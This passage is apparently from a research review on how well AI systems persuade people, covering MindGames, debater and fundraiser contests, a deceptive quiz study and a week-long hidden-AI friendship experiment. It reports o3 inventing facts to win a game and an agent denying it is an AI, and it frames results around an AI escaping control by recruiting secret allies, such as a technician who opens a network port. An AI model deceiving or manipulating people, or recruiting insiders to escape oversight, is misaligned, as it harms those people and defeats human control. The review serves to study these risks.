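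o3 could manage without questions partly because people offer information unprompted. A target who asks which plan would do most for the environment reveals a preference. Moore and colleagues divide the task into getting this information and using it to decide what to disclose. The results against the bot suggest that o3 is good at deciding what to disclose but poor at getting the information, so it benefits when a target volunteers it.

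People were also more flexible than the bot. In a tie, the bot always kept its first choice, but a person could give way without being worse off. To see how much such differences mattered, the researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation in the second experiment. In the hidden condition, it would have switched to the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. This figure probably exaggerates the difference between people and the bot, because a persuader can stop giving reasons once a person agrees, perhaps before disclosing the facts the bot would have needed.

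Targets could yield to the persuader and still choose sensibly. Their choices matched the bot's in 61% of games, were equally good in another 20% and were better in 19%. But they rarely found the best proposal for themselves. They would have earned a dollar for each game in which they did, and their average bonus was nine cents, compared with 55 cents for persuaders.

Some of o3's arguments also relied on invented details. In one game about ocean energy, o3 told a target that the turbines in its favoured plan would serve as reefs, that towns would receive a 2% royalty and that analysts expected coastal incomes to rise by 12%. The game specifies only whether each plan raises or lowers energy production, marine health and economic benefits for the coast. When the target asked about the royalty and the turbines, o3 invented more details, and the target was persuaded. If the inventions changed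 the target's mind, this was manipulation, and o3 needed little insight into the target beyond the remark that ocean health mattered most to them. A few printed transcripts can't show how much of o3's success came from inventing details.

Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 won by flooding the conversation with information, but their own data give this explanation little support. After they controlled for message length, the number of facts disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with people. In the role-play experiment, longer messages were associated with fewer wins. Contests with champion debaters and professional fundraisers test the explanation more directly.

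### An inability to ask, or a habit of not asking

The claim that o3 shows no planning theory of mind rests mainly on its 6% against the bot. People drop hints, and language models learn from text in which people do so, but the bot reveals nothing unless asked. It has a stock reply offering to answer questions about what it knows or likes, but sends it only after a message that neither asks nor discloses anything, so a persuader who keeps disclosing facts may not see the offer until late. GPT-4o also made mistakes in sorting messages. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater said contained a disclosure.

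Still, like the suspicious data-centre technician who types one-word answers, the bot won't volunteer what a persuader needs to know. The technician is harder to read because she can lie or refuse to answer, while the bot answers every question honestly. Persuading her would take at least the skill that o3 failed to show here. The participants who were easier to persuade had agreed to a friendly conversation and had nothing important to lose. Moore and colleagues expect that people may outperform o3 when the target examines arguments carefully, and they propose an experiment to test this.

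The failure may also have little to do with understanding minds. Moore and colleagues accept that weak planning or memory could produce the same scores. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and the hidden condition adds several steps of planning. Overload seems unlikely because o3 handled the facts well in the revealed condition, but a model that plans poorly over several steps would fail the hidden condition even if it understood people perfectly.

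The 2025 paper contains a better clue in its results for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. In the hidden condition, o1-preview won between 10% and 20% of its games (the paper gives inconsistent figures). Moore and colleagues then tested changes to the set-up, with 20 games for each. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences did not improve results. But after o1-preview read a transcript of one successful game, it won 60%. When the rules made it choose on every turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80%, about the same as its 78% in the revealed condition.

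So o1-preview could use the answers once it had them, but it rarely asked for them. It lacked the propensity to ask more than the capability, and someone who wanted a persuasive system could correct that with a better set-up. A test of the model's default behaviour would not show that this was possible. The same changes got weaker models, without the extra reasoning, to ask more questions, in some cases in every game. They did not win more often, because asking helps only a model that can work out what to do with the answer.

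A system that already has the information may not need to ask for it. In the revealed condition, o3 beat human persuaders against every kind of target. That condition resembles the position of an assistant that has read someone's messages for a year. A system that is bad at asking questions would therefore have more trouble with a stranger than with one of its regular users.

### Losing the thread over many turns

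Language models often respond too soon, even in tasks that involve no persuasion. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user reveal ordinary test questions piece by piece. In one example, the model first receives only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The next turns reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, so the right answer is five hours. A model that answers "three hours" before it receives the detail about melting has to recognize the error and redo the calculation.

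Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average scores were 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces than when the original question arrived whole. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so the wording did not cause the drop. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same question more than doubled. The models made assumptions early, offered full answers too soon and then relied on those answers. o3, which also played MindGames, kept 64% of its score when the information arrived in pieces.

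The tasks were programming, database queries, arithmetic and similar work, and the simulated user never lied or resisted, so the study does not measure live social skill. But something similar happened in MindGames. In the 2025 hidden games, human success rose from zero after the first message to 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth, while the models did about equally well with one message or eight. Inconsistency would be especially damaging for a secret recruiter, who may be reported after one bad conversation.

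Some evidence suggests that this weakness can be reduced without a more capable model. When Laban and colleagues had the user repeat everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it got the full question at once. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misjudge what the user intends rather than lack ability. They report that a method based on this idea significantly reduces the drop in performance in a range of models.

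### GPT-5 and beliefs changed through action

The MindGames results show no progress between o1-preview (September 2024) and o3 (April 2025) at working out what a target wants when the target doesn't say. If anything, o3 scored lower in the hidden condition. But o3 is 18 months old as of October 2026, and one newer model, GPT-5 (August 2025), has done much better on a related test.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to change what characters believe by controlling what those characters see. In one example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine several goals or involve one character's beliefs about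 another's. There were 600 tasks, 440 of them with at least one false belief. For each task, the researchers also wrote an ordinary story with questions about who believes what.

| False-belief tasks | Passed by acting | Passed by answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
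| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7.3% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human group. The table also shows that a story test can reveal little about planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions best but passed only a third of the tasks when it had to act. GPT-5 passed 74 tasks by acting even though it got the questions about them wrong.

The comparison with people is rough, because the 40 participants dragged characters around a picture while the models typed commands. The researchers switched to pictures because people in a pilot did unexpectedly badly with text. The rise from almost nothing to 80% exaggerates the pace of progress, because the Haiku models are small as well as old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than seven weeks after GPT-5 but passed fewer than half the tasks.

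Every model, like the human group, created true beliefs more easily than false ones. In a summary on Prolific's website, Slater and colleagues treat this as modest reassurance, since manipulation usually depends on false beliefs. But they add in their paper that the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

GPT-5's success does not show that it would have beaten the MindGames bot. Slater and colleagues' characters go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they have seen. They have no wishes for the model to discover, and it never has to ask them anything. The test is more like the revealed condition, where o3 already did better than people, than the hidden one, where o3 failed.

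## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

In MindGames, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, but those people had no special training and could earn only a small bonus. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The paper updates one that the researchers released under a different title in June 2026. Most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

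The AI systems beat every group of people they faced. They lost their lead only when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as a person, and they still matched the best debaters.

### Who the AI systems faced

Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants recruited through Prolific rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned persuader, either a human or an AI system, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes and six turns, each with one message and one reply. A control group instead chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings of the people it talked to and those of the control group, adjusted for their first ratings. The researchers did not tell participants whether their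 partner was a person.

The researchers tried to give the humans every advantage. To find gifted amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations, and they invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote, so everyone argued about subjects on which the debaters expected to do well. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers. In each skilled group, the four most persuasive people won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament's top performers also earned about £8 extra per conversation, depending on how they did relative to AI.

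| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

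The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They moved opinions by about 13 percentage points. Their lead of 4.6 points over the debaters is based on the AI systems from all three opinion experiments combined. In the debaters' own experiment, the AI systems led by 6.0 points.

Selection and training did help people, since the debaters had almost twice the effect of ordinary Prolific workers. The canvassers did less well than the debaters, but they had no practice conversations on the platform and no say in the topics. In the first two experiments, AI's average effect was 13.9 pp, while the best individual, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp. AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to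 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

An older model did less well in formal debating. *This House Debates AI* tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21. But outside raters scored those debates as performances, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect on the person in the conversation.

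### Real money for a charity

People can agree with a policy without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the persuaders asked for money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

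People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence in the pound more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7 pence difference, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

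Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on empathy and on how enjoyable the conversation was. They even rated it higher on techniques its instructions did not prescribe, such as getting them to commit to something small first. The researchers warn that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

This result is closer to recruitment than a shift on an agreement scale is, because people did what the persuader asked. But they gave part of a small windfall to a well-known charity, and nobody could blame them for it, whereas a technician who opens a network port for a stranger could lose her job.

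### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by coaching the humans and slowing the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterward, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which may be due to chance. The resulting effect of 9.7 percentage points was the largest by humans in the study, but AI still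 led by 4.1 points in this experiment.

Other AI persuaders had to write like debaters. A random delay averaging 92 seconds held back each reply, and the researchers told the models how long a message should be. Models follow such instructions loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the intended average message length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already held. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 by the halfway point, its next target is 45. The slowed AI ended up averaging 55 words per message.

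The slowed AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The slowed AI also did 4.2 points worse than AI at full speed.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's edge comes from the amount of information it can deliver. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing it down lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 3 claims to 6 is worth roughly as much as going from 15 to 30. The number of accurate claims was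 a poorer predictor. Participants hardly noticed false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

In MindGames, by contrast, disclosing more facts did not increase success. The two results may be compatible, because the game has a small, fixed set of facts, while a debater on British housing policy can always find another argument.

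The experiment does not show that the claims themselves persuaded people, because it changed message length and reply speed together. A person who has to wait a minute and a half for each reply has more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to argue back. Their chat window also blocked pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. A canvasser with a file of prepared facts might do better without those restrictions.

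Even when it wrote at a debater's pace, AI matched people with an average of nine years of competitive experience, after they had done about 16 hours of paid research and coaching. Slowing AI down would make it less persuasive, but it would still be as persuasive as the best humans in the study and could hold thousands of conversations at once.

But the slowed AI matched the debaters only in the length and pace of its messages. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. The 54% increase after coaching also implies that the debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, less than half as many as the slowed AI. They may have achieved the same effect by choosing facts that suited the person, or something other than facts may have persuaded people. The study did not test which, though this question bears more directly on live social skill than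 the rest of the comparison does.

### What rapport could add

All the AI persuaders in the opinion experiments had instructions to argue with information. The results therefore show how persuasive AI can be when it presents facts rapidly, but not how it would have done if it had tried to win people's trust.

The instruction came from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The models used one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Those told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend more on the listener did worse than simply being told to be persuasive: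 moral reframing, which fits an argument to the other person's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

Information about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 pp on average and never more than 1 pp. An earlier experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested that personal data helped more. As described in eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, GPT-4 outperformed human opponents in 64.4% of debates with a clear result when it had their personal data. The newer, larger study deserves more weight on the average effect of such data in political conversation.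 Neither study gave a model months of a person's messages, which a long-standing assistant would have.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a fixed 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The fixed message therefore had roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversation's effect, even though it could not respond to the reader. The conversations' advantage may not come from responding well, because they lasted nine minutes on average and had room for far more material.

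The same study came closest to training a model to adapt. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, this model picked the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of two freely available models by 2.3 pp, and made a small one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 pp. The selected replies from the freely available models also contained more claims, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of better adaptation from that of more information.

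These techniques also made the models less truthful. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models run out of reliable facts when they try to include more.

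Human persuaders in the debating experiments said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points. However, the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts weren't working.

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that models persuade by understanding people. The models it tested debated well, but when evaluating debates, they agreed with human judges barely more often than chance.

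The case that rapport adds little is fairly strong for a single political conversation between strangers, but much weaker for friendships, working relationships and anything secret. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text happens between people who already know each other, as when a doctor writes to a patient, and that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders their audience trusts. Fourteen minutes is also too short to test whether people trust an AI more after days of contact.

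### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Of those from the opinion experiments, 2,782 rated the same proposals once more, between five and ten months after their conversations. These are the effects among the people who returned:

| Persuader | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
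| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

At a follow-up, AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero, the humans' was indistinguishable from zero, and AI was still 1.5 percentage points ahead. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to AI were just as likely to return for it as those who had talked to humans.

In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the newer follow-up, about a seventh of AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so the two figures can't be plotted as a single decay curve, but both suggest that the effect fades steadily.

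About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give. By then, neither the canvassers' conversations nor Claude's still had a detectable effect on donations.

Some routes to harm hardly depend on how long the persuasion lasts. The technician has to open the port only once, and the system may have escaped by the time she has second thoughts. A secret ally has to stay loyal for months, and one conversation of the kind tested here would probably not achieve that. But a system could talk to its allies every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect.

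### Losing credibility over ten questions

Repeated contact can also damage a persuader's credibility. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

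| | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was the better persuader in both cases, and its lead was larger when it was deceiving people. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% of their answers right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62% when a human did.

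Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' success stayed level. Claude started about 13 percentage points (pp) ahead and lost about 1 pp with each further question, which would leave it about 4 pp ahead by the tenth. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 pp ahead of the earlier human persuaders and lost 0.8 pp per question, so its lead was gone by the end.

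The decline came mainly from questions on which the models argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's efforts, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made almost no difference to how often they followed that person later. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the model once they had seen it argue confidently for something false. Both models also repeated the same phrases more than humans did, which may have made their tactics easier to recognise.

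The researchers link Claude's initial success to its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". A very confident persuader gains a lot while people believe it but may lose more when it turns out to be wrong. The debating experiments do not support this as a general explanation of AI's lead, because AI used fewer such words than the humans in those experiments, and controlling for them did not reduce its advantage. Claude's messages in the quiz were also about five times as long as people's, so its success may have come partly from how much it wrote, as in the later contests.

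This may be the most relevant result of the three studies for a system that needs allies. The AI persuader lost credibility within only ten questions, but it had to argue for a wrong answer about half the time. A system free to choose when to lie could tell the truth for months and lie once. The experiment shows that frequent lies damage an AI persuader's credibility, but not how much trust a patient one could build.

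### The sceptics' prediction about self-interest

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published before most of these results, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the prominent sceptics and computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, predicted limits to AI persuasion. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence.

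A May 2026 LessWrong essay, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that events are already proving Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. It cites the debates in which GPT-4 had personal data, and several suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. The debates do not test the prediction, because changing your mind in a debate doesn't involve acting or losing anything. Suicide is the gravest harm people can do to themselves, but it is hard to know what a conversation contributed to any of these deaths, and they offer no comparison with trained humans.

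The controlled experiments each meet part of the description:

| Experiment | Trained human persuaders | People acted | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on policy | yes | no | nothing |
| Donations to Save the Children | yes | yes | up to £1 of a bonus |
| Quiz with wrong advice | no | yes | pay for correct answers |

The donation experiment comes close to contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest. AI clearly outperformed professional fundraisers, and people gave up real money. But someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may want to give it. If generosity counts as acting against self-interest, the result is evidence against the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that they meant more harmful actions.

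People in the quiz lost money by listening, but they believed the answer was right, so they were trying to serve their own interest and failed, like victims of fraud. If acting against one's own interest includes being defrauded, Claude's 10-percentage-point lead in deception counts against the prediction, but only weakly, because its rivals were ordinary participants with a bonus and no training. The quiz is not relevant if the prediction covers only people who know what they are giving up.

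These experiments also didn't give the humans a team or a tool. This matters because AI's lead over the debaters depended on how much it could write. A simple automated tool, such as software that let a canvasser send prepared facts with one click, might close some of that lead. The results therefore make the prediction somewhat less plausible, but they don't test it fairly. A fair test would be hard to run because it would require talking people into something that seriously harms them.

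Other writers accept that AI does well in experiments but doubt how far the results apply outside them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that persuasive ability may be harder to turn into influence in the real world. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, concludes that AI systems beat professionals in the laboratory but probably not yet outside it. Linch counts building relationships and shaping what a whole group takes for granted as persuasion, and short conversations with strangers test neither.

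One reason for the doubt is that people outside the study may pay less attention. The participants had chosen to take part and earned about £12 an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it would be difficult to keep people reading for 14 minutes elsewhere. A technician at the end of a long shift, for example, could close the chat window after the first 294-word reply.

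## A week-long test of trust between people and a hidden AI

Fifteen-minute conversations, like those with the debaters and fundraisers, leave little time to build trust. In romance-baiting scams, which depend on trust, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks or months, then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in these scams and ran a week-long experiment in which an AI agent posed as a human friend.

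The agent won more trust than human operators did, and more people did what it asked. But only 22 people completed the experiment, and the interviews may be better evidence of how much live social skill it takes to win this kind of trust.

### Seven days, two partners and one request

The participants were volunteers from a university community and its networks, from 12 countries in all. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agent denied being an AI if anyone asked.

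The human operators worked at a university and, after six hours of training, chatted as part of their regular jobs. The researchers gave both partners a seven-day agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could carry out a plan for building trust without requiring it to devise one.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI partner succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. Participants also rated how far they agreed with statements about each partner, on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI partner scored higher on all four sets of statements:

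| What the statements covered | *p* for the AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust, such as being able to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection, such as feeling less lonely after a chat | 0.020 |
| Reliability, such as keeping promises | 0.076 |
| Trust online, such as being comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Average of all four | 0.007 |

The lead was clearest for warmth, while the lead in reliability could more easily be due to chance. But a secret ally who risks losing a job or going to prison would probably care more about whether the system keeps its promises than about how pleasant it is to talk to.

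Participants described the agent as a good listener and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant asked whether "he" was using AI to reply, and believed the agent when it said it was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. Losing track of the conversation badly hurt models' performance in the tests by Laban and colleagues, but it did little to damage the agent's relationships with people who already liked it.

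### How much 22 people can show

Gressel and colleagues report the compliance rates only as percentages. The closest whole-number counts are 10 out of 22 people for the AI (exact 95% confidence interval 24% to 68%) and 4 out of 22 for the human operators (5% to 40%).

The intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the gap is real, because the same people met both partners. A better test ignores everyone who treated the two requests alike and looks at those who installed only one app. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to pick one app as the other. The result depends on how many people installed both, which the percentages don't reveal:

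| Installed both apps | Only the AI's | Only the human's | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The gap is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. Gressel and colleagues call the gap significant but report no test of it. The result for trust is firmer, since the *p* of 0.007 for the average score would stay below 0.05 even after a strict correction for five comparisons.

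Another ten people started the experiment but withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest. Real targets also drop out when they lose interest. If those ten count as refusals, the compliance rates fall to 31% and 13%.

The comparison also depends on the human operators. They had much less practice than real scammers, and Gressel and colleagues expect that a syndicate's staff would do better. They don't say how many operators there were, and if there were only two or three, one dull conversationalist could have lowered the human score. The agent's lead may also be partly due to constant attention, since it could keep chatting without a break. That attention would be as useful to an attacker as skill, but it isn't evidence that the model understood people well.

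The AI and human partners also recommended different apps. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have found one more useful than the other.

Both requests were also unusually easy to grant. The partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, and participants received a modest payment for completing the week, so installing an app for someone on the team may have felt like part of what they were paid to do. This probably raised both rates, but it doesn't explain why the AI did better.

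After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which one. Random guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Gressel and colleagues attribute the high score to hindsight, and they are probably right that few participants seriously suspected the agent during the week. But the chats evidently contained clues that people could use once they knew to look. A hidden AI recruiter might therefore lose much of its advantage if somebody warned its targets.

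*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper by other researchers on fraud with generative AI, treats the result as more certain than it is, calling it direct evidence that AI outperforms human operators at building trust over time.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week and win at least as much trust as briefly trained staff.

### Who does the work in a scam compound

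Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers. Most of the scammers were victims of human trafficking whom criminal syndicates had forced to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 insiders included team leaders, managers and money launderers.

The insiders described three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers, often by pretending to have messaged a wrong number. They then spend weeks or months building trust with those who respond. Finally, senior staff take over and extract the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The remaining 13% handled the extraction, along with management, money laundering and technology. The 87% comes from this single division, but 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs.

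This division of labour suggests that the long middle stage needs only modest skill. Newcomers can do it after some training, and one survivor said of the scripts that "we just had to copy and paste". Victims' trust also survives when another worker takes over the account, which suggests that it depends more on the invented character than on any one worker's understanding of what the victim wants.

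But a head count measures how much time a stage takes, not how difficult it is. The same survivor described extensive training in how to give targets "emotional value". Much of the skill may lie with the people who write the scripts and supervise the workers. One victim recalled refusing to invest for a long time. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage his account instead. The scammer was therefore adapting well to resistance before the victim had invested anything.

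Managers may also take over for reasons unrelated to conversation, such as keeping control of the money. One worker said the manager stepped in only after the victim had agreed to invest. Still, insiders consistently described the last stage as the one requiring improvisation and careful reading of emotions, and syndicates reserve it for their most skilled operators.

Scripts work partly because scammers choose their targets. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. An AI system looking for secret allies could filter the same way, unless it needed one particular person.

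*DiPS* (2026), a study of persuasion in high-stakes situations, found a similar weakness in language models that had to depart from a script. The models persuaded residents to accept their help 77% to 84% of the time when residents behaved as expected, but only 47% to 60% of the time when residents made new demands or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. Overall, the models succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 89% for human operators in earlier studies. The models did worst when a resident needed a concrete commitment, such as a vehicle, because they wrote plausible replies without arranging anything coherent.

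Scammers already use language models, but mostly as assistants. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies. None described fully automating the trust-building stage, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which examines cybercrime forums, found that even automated chat services close to the romance-fraud trade needed substantial human review. Some forum members thought automation was making real human contact more valuable. Existing safety filters are unlikely to stop such scams, because the messages that build trust look like ordinary friendly conversation.

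### Attachment over several weeks

No one seems to have repeated the hidden-AI experiment on a larger scale, but several studies have followed people who knew they were talking to an AI. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults chat with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

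The warm versions were 11 points more engaging at first on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet their sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week, and was 6 points higher with the warm versions. At the end of the month, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were about twice as high in this group as among people who had talked to the model only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

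People became most attached to a moderately warm model, and the warmest version put them off. Giving the model access to a person's earlier chats made little difference to most measures, even though people noticed when it remembered them. So a model far weaker than the best of its time could create some attachment without adapting its manner to each person or knowing much about them.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a shorter experiment, even though the AI's answers were written in advance and could not adapt to what participants wrote. Participants who believed they were exchanging personal stories with a human felt closer to their partner when the answers came from the AI than when they came from real people. The AI's answers disclosed more about its invented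 characters.

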